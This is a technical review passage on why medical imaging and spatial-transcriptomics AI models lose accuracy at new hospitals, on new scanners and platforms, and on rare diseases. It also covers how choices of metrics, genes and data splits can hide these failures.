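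Testing a model at a new hospital can't reveal a shortcut that also works there. For example, a model that detects collapsed lungs by recognising the drain used to treat them may do well at any hospital where most patients with the condition have already had treatment.

### Recent tests at several hospitals

Recent models still lose accuracy at new hospitals, often without much change in AUC. Chamveha, Promwiset and colleagues (2026), in *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation*, tested a Thai chest-radiograph product they had developed on 874,858 images from one Bangkok hospital. The average AUC for nine conditions was 0.994 on 19,871 other images from that hospital and 0.970 on 5,992 images from 13 hospitals across Thailand. With the thresholds unchanged, average sensitivity fell from 92.4% to 82.2%, so the share of positive cases the product missed more than doubled.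 For atelectasis, the partial collapse of a lung, sensitivity fell from 91.1% to 66.9%, although the AUC was still 0.983.

The position of the threshold can't fully explain the lower sensitivity, although the developers attribute it to this and say that the model separates diseased from healthy cases nearly as well as before. If every score had dropped by the same amount, specificity would have risen as sensitivity fell, but both fell for all nine conditions, so no single new threshold could restore both. Either the new images were harder to classify, or scores rose at some hospitals and fell at others, in which case a separate threshold for each hospital would help. Results for each hospital would show which it was, but Chamveha and colleagues pooled all 13.

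A threshold can also fail almost completely. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the network that did best on the NIH's public dataset classified almost every image as negative on another public dataset, MIMIC-CXR, with a sensitivity of 0.1% and a specificity of 99.9%. Across all the networks and datasets in the study, AUC fell much less than F1, and the size of the drop depended more on the pair of datasets than on the network's design.

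Some results did hold up at new sites. *Merlin* (2024) tested a foundation model, trained on abdominal CT scans and text, on 37,855 abdominal scans from three outside sites and 6,243 chest scans from one of them. Without further training, the model recognised 30 abdominal findings with consistent accuracy across the sites, and its average F1 was 19.7% higher than that of the next-best design. On the chest scans, it matched or beat three models built for chest CT. These margins compare the model with others, so they don't measure how much accuracy it lost at the outside sites.

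### Breast screening at a fixed threshold

In breast screening, a shift in a model's scores can change how many women have to return for more tests. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography model on 115,973 women from five British screening services. Its sensitivity was 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first radiologist or other trained reader, and its specificity was 94.3%, against 95.2%. Both sensitivities are low because the study counted cancers that appeared up to 39 months later. The model performed well at all five services, but it recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer Hologic machine and 6.3% of those scanned on an older one.

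The researchers then ran the model at 12 London sites in 2023 and 2024 without affecting anyone's care. They had set its thresholds using images from about 2016. It flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the researchers raised the thresholds, aiming to bring the model within two percentage points of the first reader. They succeeded at the first service (6.7% against 4.7%) but not at the second (10.0% against 4.7%). The problem did not show in the AUC, which was 0.98 in both the earlier data and the live test.

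A software update can have a similar effect on a machine already in use. Four mammography machines in north-east Scotland received an update at different times. A commercial AI product flagged between 8% and 13% of women each month before the update and between 24% and 39% afterwards, while the first human reader's recall rate hardly changed. According to Mackenzie and colleagues, the update had altered the sharpness of the images in a way people could barely see. Setting separate thresholds for the two software versions brought the AI's overall flag rate down to 13%.

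Setting a different threshold for each machine doesn't always solve the problem. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, applied another commercial product to 22,673 mammograms from six Swiss sites. They first chose the single threshold that gave the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity over all the images, then chose a threshold for each machine in the same way.

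| Machine | Cancers | Flagged, shared threshold | Sensitivity, shared threshold | Flagged, own threshold | Sensitivity, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 74 | 23.5% | 90.5% | 12.9% | 87.8% |
| GE | 21 | 22.7% | 90.5% | 17.2% | 90.5% |
| Philips | 35 | 5.0% | 65.7% | 8.4% | 77.1% |

With the shared threshold, the product missed 12 of the 35 cancers on Philips images. With a separate threshold it still missed 8, whereas the radiologists had missed 2. Blum and colleagues conclude that screening programmes may have to stop using AI on some machines, but the evidence against the Philips machine is weaker than that suggests. With separate thresholds, the average of sensitivity and specificity was 84.6% for Philips, 86.8% for GE and 87.7% for Siemens, and with so few cancers these differences could be due to chance. The thresholds also came from the same images used to test them,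 so all the results in the right-hand columns are somewhat optimistic.

The product gave Philips images unusually low scores, but other products give them unusually high ones. *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography* tested three AI systems on Philips images, using thresholds set on GE images. The false-positive rate rose by 442%, 63% and 436%, while the number of cancers detected rose by 33%, 11% and 33%. No standard correction therefore exists for a manufacturer's images, so each combination of product and machine needs its own test.

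### Images, patients or labels

Differences in how hospitals label images can lower a model's results at a new hospital, as can differences in the images and patients. Often several things change together. In *Interpretable dynamic quantitative vascular morphometry features using SHAP*, the outside hospital used a different contrast phase, slices about twice as thick and different treatments, so the slightly lower AUCs there can't be attributed to any one of these differences.

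In pathology, rescanning a slide isolates the effect of image appearance, but a second X-ray exposes the patient to more radiation. Processing the same raw data in two ways avoids this, although screening units rarely keep raw mammograms for long. The next best option is to compare results from the same clinic before and after an update, as in Scotland. The two periods included different women, but the human reader's recall rate stayed stable, so a sudden change in the patients is unlikely to explain the difference in results.

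Comparing machines at different clinics is less reliable because the patients may differ too. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI performs well in breast screening, but density complicates the picture* reports that an AI system's measurements of breast density in Norway varied with the machine's manufacturer. But women scanned on Hologic machines were more likely to live in cities, which may explain part of the difference. Blum and colleagues partly addressed this problem by adjusting for age, breast density, family history and other characteristics. The average score on Philips images was still about 10 points lower than on the others, so differences between patients probably weren't the main cause.

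To test for the effect of patient mix, researchers can compare patients who had the same probability of disease before the scan. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (Wang, Zhang and Oberst, 2025) estimated this probability from earlier clinical information. Chest-radiograph models generally had lower AUCs among patients for whom it was higher. Performance also fell when the researchers matched or reweighted patients so that the earlier information no longer predicted the label. A model could therefore do worse at a hospital with sicker patients, even if that hospital used the same machines as the others.

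Another approach is to have a radiologist read the same images. *Bayesian additive regression trees for machine learning* tested an MRI model that distinguishes harmless fatty tumours from ones that may need closer treatment, leaving out each of five hospitals in turn. The model's AUC was 0.78 at one hospital and 0.92 at another, while the radiologist's was 0.79 and 0.97. The first hospital's cases were probably harder, so the model's lower AUC there is not enough to show that it failed to transfer. Poor image quality could also have hindered both the model and the radiologist.

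Disease frequency alone doesn't adequately explain a change in sensitivity. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* compares studies of software for finding blood clots in the lungs on routine CT scans. Sensitivity was 82.5% where 1.3% of the scans showed clots, 95.5% where 2.2% did, and 90.7% where 4.0% did. The paper suggests that the low frequency may explain the lowest figure. But sensitivity counts only patients who have clots, so it changes only if the clots are different, for instance smaller. Sensitivity also doesn't rise steadily with frequency in these studies, and the lowest figure comes from only about 40 patients with clots.

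To rule out differences in labelling, researchers should have the same people label both hospitals' images by the same rule, or use a separate test as the reference. Labelling may explain part of the large difference in pneumonia rates that Zech and colleagues found. Their software counted a Mount Sinai image as positive even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, while the NIH and Indiana labels were stricter. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* used CT scans instead of radiograph reports as the reference at four centres in two countries. Sensitivity for fluid around the lungs still ranged from 69% to 91%. Patient mix may explain some of that range, since the share of patients with fluid varied from 4% to 33%. One centre also had only 13 such cases.

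DeGrave and colleagues tested whether differences in labelling explained why their networks did worse on images from another source. The positive images in their online collection probably showed visible signs of COVID-19, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, so some patients labelled positive in the Spanish data may have had normal-looking lungs. The team relabelled the Spanish images, counting one as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of the disease. The networks still did much worse on images from the other source, so this difference in labelling was not the main cause.

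## Platform and tissue differences in spatial transcriptomics

The gene expression measurements in spatial transcriptomics have their own defects, and models use these measurements in two ways. Some analyse measured expression, for example to map which parts of a section are tumour, healthy tissue or clusters of immune cells. Others predict expression from an ordinary H&E slide, because measuring it is slow and expensive. Measurement errors therefore affect the inputs of the first kind of model and the prediction targets of the second.

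*A Multimodal Foundation Model of Spatial Transcriptomics and Histology for Biological Discovery* (Xiang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) presents STORM, a model that can use images together with measured expression or make predictions from H&E alone. When it grouped tissue spots using both images and expression, the agreement between its maps and pathologists' annotations, measured by the adjusted Rand index, was 0.40 for kidney cancer and 0.60 for lung cancer. Its predictions from H&E alone show how much results can vary between platforms.

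### Spots, cells and gene panels

Visium, a common sequencing-based platform, captures RNA in spots 55 µm wide whose centres are 100 µm apart. It covers more than 18,000 genes, but each spot mixes the RNA of several cells. An older platform has spots 100 µm wide, and the newer Visium HD has a continuous grid of 2 µm squares.

Xenium and CosMx are imaging-based platforms. Software outlines the cells in their images (segmentation) and assigns each RNA molecule to a cell. Both platforms detect only the genes on a chosen panel, which may have a few hundred genes or about 5,000. The Xenium samples in *Towards Scalable Context-Aware Single-Cell Spatial Transcriptomics Prediction from Histology Images* (2026) have panels of 280 to 480 genes that together cover 1,915, which means many genes are measured in only some samples.

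### What changes the image and what changes the counts

| Source of difference | Stained image | Measured counts |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen or fixed tissue | Cells and stain look different | A different amount of RNA survives |
| RNA decay | Often no visible change | Counts fall, sometimes to zero |
| Diffusion of RNA | No change | RNA moves into neighbouring spots or cells |
| Capture efficiency | No change | The platform misses some genes more than others |
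| Panel choice | No change | Some genes have no measurement |
| Cell segmentation | No change | Some RNA goes to the wrong cell |
| Misalignment | The tile shows the wrong place | Counts are correct but belong to another tile |
| Batch | Colour and sharpness vary, as in a site signature | Counts shift across a whole slide |

Most of these differences affect only the measured counts, so a correct prediction can be scored as an error. For example, *Evidence of off-target probe binding affecting 10x Genomics Xenium gene panels* reports that some Xenium probes also bind RNA from the wrong gene. A correct prediction of the intended gene's expression will then differ from the measured count.

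Platforms also differ in how they perform on inflamed or degraded tissue. *Spatial transcriptomics atlas of inflammatory bowel disease to guide implementation* compares CosMx and Xenium on fixed gut tissue. Xenium did worse with larger panels, in inflamed tissue and where RNA had decayed. CosMx found biological signals in inflamed tissue that Xenium did not reliably detect. Someone comparing inflamed samples from one platform with healthy samples from the other could mistake a platform difference for an effect of the disease.

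Xenium is sometimes a better choice than CosMx. *Comparison of imaging-based single-cell resolution spatial transcriptomics profiling platforms* reports that, in tumour samples, Xenium's counts correlated better with ordinary RNA sequencing. The correlations were 0.62 for Xenium and 0.43 for CosMx on one set of samples, and about 0.65 and 0.58 on a newer set.

*A Large-Scale Benchmark of Cross-Modal Learning for Histology and Gene Expression* (2025) reports strong batch effects in the measured gene expression of every dataset it covers, especially for breast and colon, and finds Visium more prone to them than Xenium.

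Image quality can also matter. *Benchmarking the translational potential of spatial gene expression prediction from histology* (Wang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) applied eleven prediction methods to public breast cancer slides. The correlation between accuracy and image quality was 0.53 for one method, DeepPT, but only 0.05 for another, HisToGene.

### Results on new platforms, organs and laboratories

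The usual score takes each gene $g$ in a chosen set $S$, correlates its predicted values $\hat{y}_g$ with its measured values $y_g$ across all spots or cells, and averages the results:

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{g \in S} \mathrm{corr}(\hat{y}_g,\, y_g).$$

Xiang and colleagues report the median rather than the mean over 500 highly variable genes. They compare STORM with pathology foundation models trained only on images. The last column gives GigaPath's result in the Xenium row and Virchow's in the other rows.

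| Tissue | Platform | STORM | Pathology foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovarian cancer | Visium | 0.586 | 0.447 |
| Ovarian cancer | CosMx | 0.295 | 0.220 |
| Ovarian cancer | Xenium | 0.209 | 0.088 |
| Colorectal cancer | Visium | 0.633 | 0.266 |
| Colorectal cancer | Visium HD | 0.298 | 0.271 |
| Colorectal cancer | CosMx | 0.280 | 0.166 |

On Xenium, STORM's median correlation of 0.209 is more than double that of GigaPath, the next-best foundation model, but it is still low. A straight-line fit to the predictions would explain about 4% (the square of the correlation) of a gene's variation between cells. If the values followed a bell curve, STORM's predictions would correctly rank two random cells by their level of the gene 57% of the time, compared with 53% for GigaPath and 50% for guessing. That is far too weak for reading a gene's activity in a single cell. In *Performance of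 deep learning methods for spatial gene expression prediction from histology*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested seven older methods and found that even the best predicted most genes with average correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. They judged this insufficient for reliable use in the clinic or in research.

Correlations are much higher for some genes. STORM's correlation for ERBB2, the gene for HER2, was 0.69 in breast cancer, though Xiang and colleagues chose this gene as an illustration.

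They describe STORM as performing consistently across platforms, but its scores on the finer platforms are about half its Visium scores or less. Much of that drop may come from predicting smaller units of tissue. Tsang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Single-Cell Spatial Gene Expression from H&E using Pathology Foundation Models*, tested this on Xenium data from colon tissue. With an unchanged foundation model and a linear predictor, the mean correlation over 5,101 genes was 0.065 for single cells. It rose to 0.375 when they summed the counts within 55 µm squares, about the size of a Visium spot. Platform and tissue can't explain this difference because both were the same. Adapting the model to single cells raised the single-cell correlation to 0.174.

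Transfer to new organs varies widely. Howlader, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *MIST*, trained a model on five organs and tested it on a sixth, for each organ in turn. The mean correlation was 0.422, but correlations ranged from 0.098 for kidney to 0.720 for skin, with prostate at 0.105. Models trained on the organ itself scored 0.252 for kidney and 0.410 for prostate. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different genes, which may also be why lung scored higher when left out of training (0.687) than when included (0.589).

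A change of laboratory can lower accuracy even when the cancer and the platform stay the same. Xie and colleagues trained models on one collection of Visium breast cancer samples and tested them on another from a different source, then swapped the two, and accuracy fell in both directions. Models trained on one type of skin cancer lost only a little accuracy on melanoma or on one of the breast cancer datasets, but that test covered only the genes that were easiest to predict.

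Poor predictions of individual genes may still produce a good tissue map. Xie and colleagues found that clusters based on predicted expression sometimes matched pathologists' annotations better than clusters based on measured expression. This is weak evidence that the predicted expression is right, because the annotations, like the predictions, are based on what is visible in the image.

### A gene detected in 2% of spots

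Suppose a gene is active in 200 of the 5,000 spots on a slide, but the platform detects it in only 100 of them, or 2% of the slide. Of the detected spots, 80 are in one large area and 20 are in a small cluster of immune cells. To keep the arithmetic simple, each spot has the value 1 if the gene is active and 0 if it is not.

| Prediction | Mean squared error | Correlation with measurement |
|---|---|---|
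| Inactive everywhere | 0.020 | Undefined |
| Active only in the 80 detected spots of the large area | 0.004 | 0.89 |
| Active in all 200 spots where it really is active | 0.020 | 0.70 |

The second prediction scores best but misses the immune cluster completely. The third is biologically perfect, but its mean squared error is no better than that of a model that never finds the gene.

If a gene is really active in a share $p$ of spots and the platform detects it in a fraction $d$ of those, a perfect prediction has a correlation of

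$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{d\,(1-p)}{1-dp}}.$$

Here $p$ is 0.04 and $d$ is 0.5, which gives an $r_{\max}$ of 0.70. If the gene were active in 20% of spots and the platform detected a tenth of them, it would still appear in 2% of spots, but $r_{\max}$ would be only 0.29. Missed RNA could therefore account for part of the low scores on Xenium, but the correlation alone can't show how much.

Averaging over genes hides the failure further, because one gene has little effect on the mean. If 49 other genes have a correlation of 0.50 and this one falls from 0.70 to 0, the mean falls from 0.504 to 0.490. If the model predicts the same value everywhere for this gene, its correlation is undefined and the gene may drop out of the score. For example, in *Is H&E Image-to-Spatial Transcriptomics Simpler Than It Looks?*, Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026) average only over genes with a defined correlation,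 which would give 0.50 here.

The same weakness on sparse genes appears in real data. All eleven methods that Wang and colleagues tested had lower correlations for genes with more zeros. In the skin data of Xie and colleagues, accuracy collapsed as the share of zeros approached 100%.

Averages can hide rare cell types in a similar way. A model can get a good correlation for a gene by separating the cells that line the gut from all the others, even if it can't predict how the gene's expression varies within either group. Tsang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet shown whether their model captures this variation. When they scored cell types separately, their adaptations improved predictions for T cells relatively little, perhaps because these cells are small and have similar-looking nuclei.

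### Which genes enter the average

The choice of genes can change the score more than the choice of model. The adapted model of Tsang and colleagues had a mean correlation of 0.643 on the 50 genes with the strongest spatial patterns, 0.356 on 76 genes linked to bowel disease, and 0.174 on all 5,101 genes. Howlader and colleagues tested one method on three sets of 50 genes, chosen by different rules, and got 0.496, 0.615 and 0.650. *HiST* reports 0.83 for breast cancer on genes selected for their spatial patterns, while *CHRep* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.27 for two breast cancer datasets on all the genes in its analysis, so the two scores are not comparable.

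Wang, Chan and colleagues defend selecting genes on the grounds that no model can predict random noise, so including genes at the limit of detection obscures real differences between methods. This is a good reason to leave out genes that the platform hardly measures. But a gene can also be sparse because the cells that express it are rare, and a selection rule based on variance or spatial pattern may remove these genes too. Reporting results by detection rate, with marker genes for rare cells listed separately, would keep the results for these genes visible.

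Some studies instead pool every gene and spot into a single correlation, which can be high even when the predictions don't use the image. Nguyen and colleagues predicted each gene's average training value at every spot. These predictions had a pooled correlation of 0.692 over ten organs, because some genes are always more active than others. The best image-based method reached 0.752, and one established method, BLEEP, scored only 0.677.

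They also separated errors in a slide's average from errors within the slide. If $e_{si}$ is the error for one gene at spot $i$ of slide $s$, $\bar e_s$ is the slide's mean error, $n_s$ is its number of spots and $N$ is the total number of spots, then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{s,i} e_{si}^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_s n_s\,\bar e_s^{\,2} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{s,i}(e_{si}-\bar e_s)^2 .$$

The second term measures whether the model puts expression in the right places. The best method explained only 11% of the variation on this part of the task.

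### Splitting by spot, slide, patient or site

Scores also depend on how researchers separate training data from test data.

| Split | What training and test data can share | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Spot | Slide, patient and laboratory | Filling gaps in a partly measured slide |
| Slide | Patient and laboratory | Predicting another section, possibly from a known patient |
| Patient | Laboratory | Predicting a new patient |
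| Site | Neither patient nor laboratory | Predicting a new patient at a new laboratory |

Splitting spots between training and test sets is reasonable for a method that learns from some spots and predicts expression at unmeasured ones, such as the one in *Central-to-Local Adaptive Generative Diffusion Framework for Improving Gene Expression Prediction* (Fang, Qian and colleagues, 2026). It is a misleading test of performance on new patients, partly because neighbouring tiles overlap. If two cells are 10 µm apart, the 48 µm tiles centred on them share about 80% of their image. *Cross-Modal Knowledge Distillation from Spatial Transcriptomics to Histology* (2026) describes a split that discards cells near the boundary between training and test areas. This removes the overlap, but both areas still come from the same patient and share the same stain and batch.

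Splitting data by slide can put nearly identical tissue in both the training and test sets. HER2ST, a widely used breast cancer dataset, has several consecutive sections from each of eight patients. *Adapting a Pre-trained Single-Cell Foundation Model to Spatial Gene Expression Generation* (2026) describes holding out one section and training on the rest, including the same patient's other sections. *Biology-Guided Context-Aware Residual Propagation for Spatial Gene Expression Prediction from Histology* (2026) uses the same dataset but holds out whole patients, which is the better test. Xiang and colleagues split their main Visium data randomly by slide, and Howlader and colleagues had no patient identifiers, so both groups' scores may overstate performance on new patients.

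In *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026), a study of leukaemia images, one classifier's AUC fell from 0.920 with a random split of images to 0.880 with a split by patient. This gives a rough idea of how much the choice of split can matter, but the gap in spatial transcriptomics could be larger or smaller.

A site split is the hardest test, but it changes the patients, the images and the counts at once. Nguyen and colleagues separate error in the slide's average from error within the slide, which can help explain a drop in performance. If the new laboratory simply captures more RNA, the log-transformed counts of well-detected genes rise by a roughly constant amount across the slide. That increases the error in the average but leaves the error within the slide almost unchanged. If the error within the slide also rises, a uniform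 difference in capture can't be the full explanation.

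## Rare tumours and rare findings

A model can fail on a rare disease or a rarely detected gene with little effect on its average score. People call a case rare for at least four reasons, and a remedy for one kind of rarity may not help with another.

The disease itself may be rare. *Pathology Foundation Models for Training-Free Case Retrieval in Salivary Gland Tumors* (Roesel, Kiermeyer and colleagues, 2026) gives the incidence of salivary gland cancers in Germany as 5.2 per million people a year. The World Health Organization recognises 21 malignant types, so a hospital may go years between two cases of the same type.

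A common disease may also take a rare form. *Where slide-level foundation-model classifiers fail on atypical breast lesions* (2026) reports tests on 547 breast tissue slides, each labelled by its most severe lesion. One slide labelled ductal carcinoma in situ, an early cancer, also contains three milder lesions, two of them atypical. A model trained on slide labels gets no separate label for those atypical areas.

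A common disease may appear in an unusual organ. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a test on lung cancers and on breast, colorectal, kidney and liver cancers that had presumably spread to the lung. One outside test set had 273 lung cancers and 5 liver cancers. The average AUC over the five classes was 0.982, and the liver class counts for a fifth of that average despite having only 5 patients. Unusual patients, such as children with an adult disease, pose the same problem.

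Finally, the disease may be missing from the model's labels, even if it is common. Small-cell carcinoma accounts for more than a tenth of lung cancers, but a model whose only labels are adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma cannot classify it correctly.

### A classifier with no right answer

A closed classifier always chooses from a fixed list. It computes a score $\ell_c$ for each label $c$ and usually turns the scores into probabilities with

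$$p_c = \frac{e^{\ell_c}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}} .$$

These probabilities add up to 1 whatever the image shows. With two labels, one of them always gets at least 0.5, so the model classifies a slide of small-cell carcinoma as one of the two cancers it has labels for.

The wrong answer can also look confident, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 2 and −3 give the first label a probability of 0.993, and so do scores of −8 and −13, although both of those are so low that the slide may resemble neither cancer. Adding training cases of the listed diseases doesn't solve this. The system needs a way to decline to answer, and *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology Whole-Slide Images* (Kahya, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares detectors meant to provide one.

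Chest-radiograph models usually score each finding separately, so an image can be scored negative for all of them. If that image shows a disease that is not among those findings, the disease gets no label and the image may pass as normal.

### An overall figure for rare cancers

During an operation, a pathologist may have to judge from a quickly frozen section whether a tumour is malignant. *A clinical-grade universal foundation model for intraoperative pathology* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes CRISP, a model for these sections built by training Virchow2 further on 81,667 frozen-section slides. The team then trained an aggregator to tell cancer from benign tissue, using 1,573 slides of six organs from one hospital. Its overall AUC for rare cancers was 0.983.

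Zhao and colleagues call a cancer rare if the United States has fewer than 40,000 new cases a year, and they apply this limit to whole organs. They list six such organs in their table but refer to seven tumour types in the text. The cases in their test sets add up to 928 cancers in the six organs. Of these, 742 (80%) were in the brain, and brain and ovary together account for 92%.

| Organ | Cancers in aggregator training | Cancers tested | AUC (95% interval) | Benign cases cleared at 95% sensitivity |
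|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 143 | 742 | 0.977 (0.967–0.987) | 85% |
| Ovary | 111 | 109 | 0.990 (0.982–0.998) | 97% |
| Soft tissue | 0 | 28 | 0.974 (0.947–1.000) | 89% |
| Cervix | 0 | 26 | 0.980 (0.956–1.000) | 87% |
| Bile duct | 0 | 14 | 0.973 (0.935–1.000) | 75% |

More training cancers came from the brain than from any other organ, twice as many as from the breast (71). The overall figure therefore mostly reflects cancers that are uncommon in the population but common in the training data. The sixth organ, the pleura (the lining around the lungs), had nine cancers in the test. If the model went from ranking these perfectly to ranking them no better than chance, the overall AUC would fall by about 0.005.

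The overall AUC is also higher than the AUC for every organ in the table except the ovary. This could be because Zhao and colleagues pooled all the cases, in which case only about a quarter of the pairs compare a cancer with benign tissue from the same organ.

The results for the less common organs are still encouraging. CRISP reached an AUC of 0.973 for bile duct, compared with 0.854 for Virchow2, and 0.980 for cervix, compared with 0.898. The aggregator was not trained on these organs, but the foundation model's training slides included both.

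But a model with a high AUC can still produce many false alarms. At the threshold for detecting 95% of bile duct cancers, the model correctly classifies only 75% of benign cases (interval 63% to 85%). Missing one of the 14 cancers would lower sensitivity to 93%, so the lowest-scoring cancer sets this threshold.

The task was also easier than a full diagnosis, because the model only had to separate cancer from benign tissue. Judging rarity by organ is crude, because a breast cancer that has spread to the brain would count as rare and a rare type of breast cancer would count as common.

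Tests on small sets of tumours can leave a model's performance almost entirely uncertain. *FOCUS* (2026), a comparison of nine foundation models on tissue from brain and nerve surgery, reports an AUC of 0.704 for CRISP on one task, with an interval of 0.219 to 1.000.

### Looking up similar cases

Some tumour types have too few cases for a classifier to learn from, so Roesel and colleagues used a search system instead. A pathologist marks a region of a slide, and software searches an archive of diagnosed cases for tiles with similar embeddings. It then ranks the cases those tiles come from and shows them with their diagnoses. The researchers tested this on 137 salivary gland tumours in 12 categories, using each case in turn as the query and the other 136 as the archive.

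With Atlas2, the highest-scoring of four foundation models, the first case on the list had the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time, and at least one of the first five had it 81.3% of the time. The figures for UNI2-h were 50.2% and 72.9%, but none of the differences between models was statistically significant.

These are averages over the 12 categories, so the rarest tumours have a large influence, unlike in the CRISP figure. Three categories had only two cases each. Those six cases are 4% of the total but determine a quarter of the average. A different result for one of them would move the average by 4.2 percentage points.

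All four models ranked the right diagnosis first for both melanomas and both carcinoid tumours, but none did so for the two basal cell adenocarcinomas. Melanoma, a common skin cancer that occasionally appears in a salivary gland, probably looks unlike the gland's own tumours, so a distinctive appearance can apparently make up for a lack of examples.

Large categories are easier to match by chance, which the average hides. The five largest have about 22 cases each. Five cases drawn at random from the archive would include a match for 57% of queries from a category of that size, but for 4% of queries from a category with two cases. Roesel and colleagues therefore compared the search results with random draws for the seven categories that had at least five cases. In four of them, every model beat chance, both for the first case retrieved and for the first three. This was not true of the other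 three, which included adenocarcinoma, a broad label that gives the search little information to match.

Searching for similar cases gives the pathologist a list rather than a single label, but the search always returns matches, so if the archive has no case of the disease, every diagnosis on the list is wrong. The similarity score is only a weak indicator of this, since it separated right from wrong matches with an AUC of 0.754 for Atlas2 and 0.653 for the smallest model. All the cases came from one hospital and one scanner model, so it is unclear how well the search would work on slides from elsewhere.

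### Weights, groups and thresholds on chest radiographs

Ordinary training can fail almost completely on rare findings. In *Long-Tailed Classification of Thorax Diseases on Chest X-Ray* (2022), a model trained without weighting the diseases was 1.7% accurate on the three rarest ones in a public dataset. Giving rare diseases more weight raised the average accuracy across the common, less common and rare groups from 16.4% to 30.9%.

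This is a larger effect than the earlier evidence on weighting would suggest, but a weight can work simply by moving the decision threshold. Suppose a finding has a true probability of $p$ on some image, and training gives positive cases $k$ times the weight of negative ones. The best prediction is then

$$p' = \frac{kp}{kp + 1 - p},$$

which is above 0.5 whenever $p$ is above $1/(1+k)$. With a weight of 19, the model calls a finding present if its true probability is more than 5%. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.05 would have the same effect without any retraining, because the order of the images is unchanged.

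Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects in *Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* They trained the same network in five ways on each of two public datasets, VinDr-CXR and MIMIC-CXR. After each training run, they chose a new threshold for each finding to maximise F1 on separate validation images, so a weight that only shifted the scores would not improve the results.

The first method used the ordinary loss, and the second used an asymmetric loss that gives less weight to easy negative cases. The third added weights for rare findings based on an "effective number" of cases, $(1-\beta^n)/(1-\beta)$, where $n$ is the actual number and $\beta$ is just below 1. The effective number levels off as $n$ grows because additional cases tend to repeat earlier ones. With $\beta = 0.999$, a finding with 10 cases gets about 100 times the weight of one with 10,000, instead of the 1,000 times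 it would get if weights were based on the actual number.

The fourth method, GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_g \; \frac{1}{n_g} \sum_{i \in g} \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of cases in group $g$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss of the model $f_\theta$ on one case. In practice, each group has a weight that increases during training while the group's loss is high. The fifth method instead based its weights on the number of training cases for each combination of finding and patient group, such as women with a collapsed lung.

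Finally, Pham and colleagues took the fifth model and changed only its thresholds for the rare findings. They chose the thresholds that gave the highest sensitivity in the worst patient group while keeping at least 5% of positive calls correct. The table shows the share of positive cases missed, averaged over the rare findings.

| Method | Missed, VinDr-CXR | Missed, MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.665 | 0.859 |
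| Asymmetric loss | 0.551 | 0.864 |
| Weights by finding | 0.614 | 0.851 |
| GroupDRO | 0.540 | 0.888 |
| Weights by finding and patient group | 0.471 | 0.866 |
| Same model, new thresholds | 0.269 | 0.741 |

On VinDr-CXR, the new weights and thresholds together cut the miss rate from 0.665 to 0.269. On MIMIC-CXR, the weights had no effect, and the thresholds lowered the rate only from 0.866 to 0.741. This is probably because the MIMIC-CXR model ranked the images poorly, and changing a threshold doesn't change the ranking. Average precision on rare findings was 0.067 on MIMIC-CXR, compared with 0.558 on VinDr-CXR.

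GroupDRO was the worst method on MIMIC-CXR. Its objective protects each group's average loss, which can itself hide a rare finding.

The VinDr-CXR result rests on very few patients. The test set of 1,500 images had 56 positive cases of the five rare findings, with 3 to 19 cases of each. The miss rates for individual findings imply that the ordinary model found 18 of the 56 cases and the final model found 47, so the final model missed 16%. The published miss rate of 0.269 is higher because it gives each finding equal weight, and half of it comes from atelectasis, where the model missed two of three cases.

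Pham and colleagues also report that the miss rate for the worse-off sex fell from 0.705 to 0.157. This is below the overall miss rate of 0.269, although the worst group's rate would normally be at least as high as the overall rate. The two figures cover different sets of patients, because the comparison by sex includes only the 49% of images that record the patient's sex.

### The cost in false alarms

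A model with a lower threshold detects more disease because it flags more images. Pham and colleagues counted how many rare-finding labels the fifth model produced per 100 studies at three settings.

| Thresholds | Labels, VinDr-CXR | Missed | Labels, MIMIC-CXR | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best F1 | 4.9 | 0.471 | 6.4 | 0.866 |
| At least 10% correct | 18.2 | 0.313 | 7.1 | 0.811 |
| At least 5% correct | 38.9 | 0.269 | 19.3 | 0.741 |

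On the 1,500 VinDr-CXR images, the lowest thresholds produced about 584 labels, of which 47 were correct. That is 11 false alarms for each case found. (One image can have several labels, so the number of patients affected may be smaller.)

If the average miss rate applies to all 2,889 rare-finding cases in MIMIC-CXR, moving from the best-F1 thresholds to the lowest ones would find roughly 360 more cases and add about 10,200 labels, or 28 extra labels per additional case. Stopping at the 10% setting would find about 160 more cases and add about 550 labels, or between three and four per additional case.

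Whether 28 extra labels are worthwhile depends on the finding and on who checks them. Pham and colleagues leave the choice to clinicians and don't present their thresholds as a recommendation. *Loss Design and Architecture Selection for Long-Tailed Multi-Label Chest X-Ray Classification* (2026) also describes setting a separate threshold for each finding as a promising next step. Its best training method required a wider margin for rarer findings and added weights only late in training.

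### Detecting unfamiliar input

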